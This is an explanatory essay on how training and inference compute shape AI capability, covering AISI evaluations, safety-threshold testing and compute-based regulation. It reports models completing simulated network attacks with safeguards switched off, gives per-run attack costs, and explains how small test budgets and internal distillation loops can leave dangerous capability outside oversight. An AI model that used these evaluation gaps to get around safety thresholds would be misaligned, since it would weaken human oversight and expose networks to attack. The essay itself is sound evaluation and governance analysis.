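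Models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ in capability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses this loss, which measures a model's error at predicting text and doesn't depend on RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's post, lists the figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

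These comparisons hold pretraining roughly constant and still show large gains, so better pretraining can't explain the gains in the first wave of reasoning models. They don't separate the effect of RL from that of longer answers, and the models ran under different test settings. They also make it less likely that better pretraining explains Ord's finding that o3 needed a third as much inference as o1. If o3 had started from a much better base model than o1, its loss should have been clearly lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis also says that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used GPT-4o as their base.

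Pretraining is a more serious complication for 2026. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of the year than it did from 2022 to 2025. Gains in measured capability didn't speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. Pretraining could have produced some of the year's improvement even if RL had stopped helping, but RL could also have contributed as much as before.

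Better methods can also raise scores without more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Kaplan says Claude models could set records with less than 10^26 FLOP because of rapid progress in algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that growth in compute hasn't accelerated, and attributes part of the recent speed-up to RL having made progress easier. If Kaplan and Davidson are right, Ord could be correct that extra compute now yields smaller gains, even though AI is improving faster than before.

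Anthropic has data that could help settle the question, and it showed METR its internal figures on RL, pretraining and the compute used for each. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

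## Gains in capability after a model is released

RL ends before a developer releases a model, but users can keep increasing inference compute for as long as they have access. A model can therefore become more capable after release even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same.

Suppose a model can find a software bug with 10 million tokens of work, and tokens cost $5 per million. The job costs $50, so a user who never spends more than $5 on a task won't see the model succeed. That could change if the user decided the bug was worth $50, or if the price fell to 50 cents per million tokens as chips and software improved. A programmer could also build a better tool around the model, one that replaces older work with summaries. Some models can hold only about 200,000 tokens in context, so without the summaries most of the 10 million may be useless.

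Higher spending and lower prices move users further along the model's inference curve, while a better tool makes the curve steeper or lets it rise for longer.

The developer could also collect many of these $50 solutions and train a new model to find similar bugs with 1 million tokens. Because the new model has different weights, the developer can test it before releasing it, whereas the original model's gains come after its tests are over.

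### What 100x more inference is worth

As long as extra inference still helps, multiplying inference compute by m has the same effect as multiplying training compute by m^(1/r). At r = 0.5, 100x more inference matches 100² = 10,000x more RL. At the Hex rate, where 10x more training replaces 15x of search, 100x more inference matches only about 50x more training.

In the log-linear formula, 100x more inference adds 2b points whatever r is, so these multiples don't measure how much better the model gets. A low r means that adding those points through RL takes more compute. If a developer increased RL compute tenfold every year, it would need four years to match the gain from users' 100x more inference at r = 0.5, but less than two at the Hex rate. Gains after release therefore matter more when r is low, because users can reach levels that RL would take much longer to provide.

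The model must be able to use the extra tokens. If its scores stop rising after the first 10x increase, the second 10x adds nothing, and the gain is equivalent to 100x more RL compute instead of 10,000x. Ruiloba Portilla found that this limit, the number of tokens at which scores peak, has generally grown from one half-year to the next.

Chip supply is another limit. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if each task takes 100x more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A large increase in inference per task is therefore likely to reach a few valuable tasks long before everyday use.

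### Tests at several budgets

OpenAI's first demonstration of o3, in December 2024, is an early example. Ord's essay for Forethought shows that o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, at a low-compute setting and 88% at a high one. The high setting used 172 times as much compute, so o3 gained about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase, roughly what o1 gained from majority voting on AIME. No version of o1 in the same chart scored above 32%, so most of o3's lead over o1 was already present at the low setting.

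The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since varied the budget much more systematically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models from May 2025 to March 2026 on five tests. The models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and a tool summarised their earlier work whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. In half of the runs, the models were told after each submission whether it was right.

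The table shows the average gain from raising each test's usual budget to the largest one McFadyen and colleagues tried. Where published budgets for a test vary, the starting point is the highest one. The last column converts the gain to a common scale.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
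| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading, because its token budget rose by only 37% and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. Scores on HealthBench, by contrast, barely improved with more than 600x as many tokens.

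All of these slopes are far below the 30 points per tenfold increase in o1's AIME graph, so the figure of 10,000x more RL doesn't apply to these tests. If the RL slope on FrontierMath were 15 points, for example, r would be 1.3, and 100x more inference would raise the score only as much as about 36x more RL. No one has published that slope, and it may well be lower on such a hard test.

The FrontierMath result is also the least certain, since McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, but it fits a pattern across their tests. The two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while later ones mostly kept improving. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, though they didn't always need fewer tokens for a given task.

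McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was right, which gives the model some of the benefit of a perfect checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more than once added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. Someone without an answer key would gain less than 9 points, because they would have to choose among the submissions.

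Success also depends on how users divide the tokens among runs. With 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, one long run succeeded 42% of the time, while at least one of ten shorter runs succeeded 61% of the time. On FrontierMath, the same split raised the success rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with it. HealthBench scores hardly rose with longer runs, but the best of ten shorter runs passed a fixed quality threshold 78% of the time, compared with 50% for one long run. A flat curve of scores against run length may therefore mean only that the testers divided the tokens in the wrong way.

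The effects are larger in cybersecurity tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures models' time horizons at an 80% success rate. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI had estimated that the best models' horizons, measured at the smaller budget, double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sixfold increase (2.6 doublings) from using 20 times as many tokens equals about a year of progress.

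Progress also appears faster with a larger token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, they would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one.

A model with a small token budget fails the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens a task needs grows roughly as the time a human takes to do it, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. Its rough examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These examples grow faster than the exponents imply, since even an exponent of 1 would give an hour-long task only 60x as many tokens as a one-minute task. The rule is therefore too imprecise for testers to calculate how many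 tokens a particular task needs.

One long task is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. No model has completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no successes, even for a model that could sometimes finish with more tokens.

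AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The quickest cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results show that a better model can succeed where an earlier one failed, but not whether Sol would have succeeded with far more inference.

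### What a safety test covers

AI companies' safety policies require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. A model that tests below the threshold at one inference budget may cross it at a larger one. Brown and Francois Chaubard discussed this problem in an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*. A company might limit its test to $10 of inference per task, but a user could combine many queries and spend $1,000, or even $1 million. The difference in spending hardly mattered for GPT-3, because combining a thousand queries didn't make it much more capable.

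McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against inference compute, along with the rules for submissions and feedback. The curve shows whether the model was still improving when the test stopped. They call growth weak if the last doubling of tokens added less than about 0.3 points, which is equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens.

That standard is hard to check. With 100 tasks and five runs at each, 0.3 points is one or two extra successes out of 500. With 12 tasks, a single late success out of 60 runs adds 1.7 points, enough to move a model from "weak" to "still growing". Showing that a model has reached its limit therefore takes many tasks as well as a large budget.

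If testers can't afford to measure a full curve, they can add a margin to the score. Suppose a model scores 35% on a test where 50% would trigger stronger safeguards. The developer expects some users to spend 10x as much per task as the testers did, and the price of running the model to halve every year for two years. After two years, those users would have 40x as much inference, or 1.6 orders of magnitude more. At the average FrontierMath slope of 11.7 points per order of magnitude, the margin is 19 points, which brings the expected score to 54%, above the threshold.

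This calculation uses the falling price of running one unchanged model. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability can fall faster, because newer models may also need fewer tokens. Using that faster rate here would overstate the old model's gain.

A margin can also be too small, because the slope may be steeper for the newest models and a new tool can change it after the test. No one can predict a future tool's effect from today's curve, so developers would have to repeat the test when much better tools appear. For hacking and other tasks where success is obvious, testers should also use results with feedback, because an attacker will know whether an attack worked.

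Larger tests are still affordable in some cases. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, five runs at each of AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, would cost at most about $15,000. But AISI found about the same absolute gain from each doubling of tokens, and raising the token limit by another factor of 100 would bring the maximum cost to about $1.5 million. AISI is trying to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget at which a model stops progressing to harder tasks.

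A low token budget can still be useful for comparing models. AISI limited its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens because the best models otherwise succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The limit kept the models comparable but understated what they could do, so the results can't establish that any of them is safe to release.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models or companies need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP, together with revenue, to identify the companies that must meet its transparency rules. These thresholds work best if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do.

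Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, a model's training compute includes computation meant to improve the model before deployment, and Ord notes that inference during training counts as training compute. The Act's total therefore includes RL rollouts but not users' inference after release.

A threshold on total training compute is insensitive to RL even when the total includes it. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and 1% as much on RL. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total only from 9.1 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the EU threshold. At r = 0.5, the tenfold increase in RL has about the same effect as using 3x as much inference compute on every task.

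Partly for this reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, has proposed a separate limit on post-training, which includes RL. Its draft international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The RL in the example would be just under the post-training limit before the increase and nine times that limit afterwards.

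Inference after release is harder to cover. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000x more inference. Ruiloba Portilla, who studied the problem during a MIRI fellowship, considers so large a jump unlikely and doubts that a model could make good use of that much more inference. Both use similar exchange rates between inference and training. At Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each one of training, 10,000x more inference would match training with about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Ord's figure.

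In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores eventually levelled off, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. This is good evidence that training-compute thresholds are still informative. But the data came mostly from question-and-answer tests and left out repeated attempts. In AISI's newer tests, models use tools for millions of tokens, and their scores often don't level off. Extra inference compute is therefore more likely to undermine thresholds for long tasks such as hacking than for exam questions.

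A regulator could account for extra inference by lowering the threshold. At the 1.4 rate, 100x more inference improves performance as much as 27x more training, so covering every model that could perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP would require a threshold of about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That would also cover many models that no one will ever run with that much inference. Ord suggests a lower threshold only for models with post-training that helps them use large amounts of inference, but warns that this would make a clear rule less clear. Counting users' inference would be harder still, because the law would have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself.

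Another option is to regulate capabilities directly. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of what it can do, and the EU's code of practice for such models requires developers to take inference into account. Ord says that SB 53 doesn't allow the same change. But capability tests have the budget problem described above, so such a rule would have to specify how much inference testers must use.

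Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, even including RL, so a rule that applied that threshold to each model would miss most of them. California's law applies to companies rather than individual models, so one model above that threshold could bring a developer under it.

Training a successor on reasoning that used a lot of inference compute creates a different gap. A developer could let a model use 100x more inference compute, train a new model to give the same answers without it, and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero improved this way over about 1,160 rounds, by Ord's estimate. If r is 0.5 for language models, using RL to replace 100x of inference compute would take a far larger increase in training compute than in Hex, though training directly on good solutions may take less.

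In 2025, Ord had not seen any company run this loop successfully with language models. Ruiloba Portilla found that falling inference costs and smaller models have made it more practical, but one can't tell from public data whether companies are doing it. All the computation would count towards the EU threshold. But Ord notes that the threshold triggers oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market, so a developer could run several rounds internally before regulators learned of any.

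### Open-weight models and the cost of extra inference

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't limit how many tokens people use, watch for misuse, or withdraw the model when someone builds a tool that makes it more capable. Users can also remove its safeguards, so testing before release has to account for every later gain in capability.

Ord argues that a shift towards inference would make open-weight models somewhat less important. If good performance takes 100x more inference, free weights save users little, because users still have to pay for the chips. For the same reason, stolen weights would be worth less to a thief who wanted to run a large service. But Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few answers, such as help with a biological weapon. That person can afford to spend heavily on each answer, so extra inference could make more models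 dangerous.

The counterargument is that most people can't afford the largest gains. Ord suggests that results from very large budgets may be like Formula 1 racing, "showing what is possible, but not what is practical". If a capability costs $1 million per task, few people can misuse it, and the developer has time to prepare before the price falls.

AISI's figures suggest that this protection is already weak for hacking. The run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, AISI's largest budget, cost $85. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. The run cost about 4% of that, though Opus 4.6 didn't finish the attack. Almost any criminal group could afford the median cost of $168 for Zero Energy, but a real network would have defenders, and the public version of the model has safeguards.

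Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* helps explain why a large token budget can still be cheap. The cost of running a model can rise because it takes on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or because it uses more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second kind of increase makes AI less competitive with people. The Last Ones needs tens of millions of tokens largely because it is a long task.

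Prices also fall, so a high cost delays wider access but doesn't prevent it. Open-weight models shorten the delay. On AISI's cyber tests, the best recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. A 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, roughly half as much as with Opus 4.5.

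DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19 for a run of the same length, so about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus. But it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older closed model, and repeated attempts won't help if every run stalls at the same step. On short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. Low prices have therefore spread the easier capabilities much faster than the hardest ones.

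Open-weight models hadn't matched Mythos Preview or the later Astra models in these tests. If the gap of 4 to 7 months holds, defenders have about that long to prepare after a closed model first shows a dangerous capability. They could have less time if the open-weight models were tested with small token budgets, because some of the capability might already be available to anyone willing to pay for more tokens.
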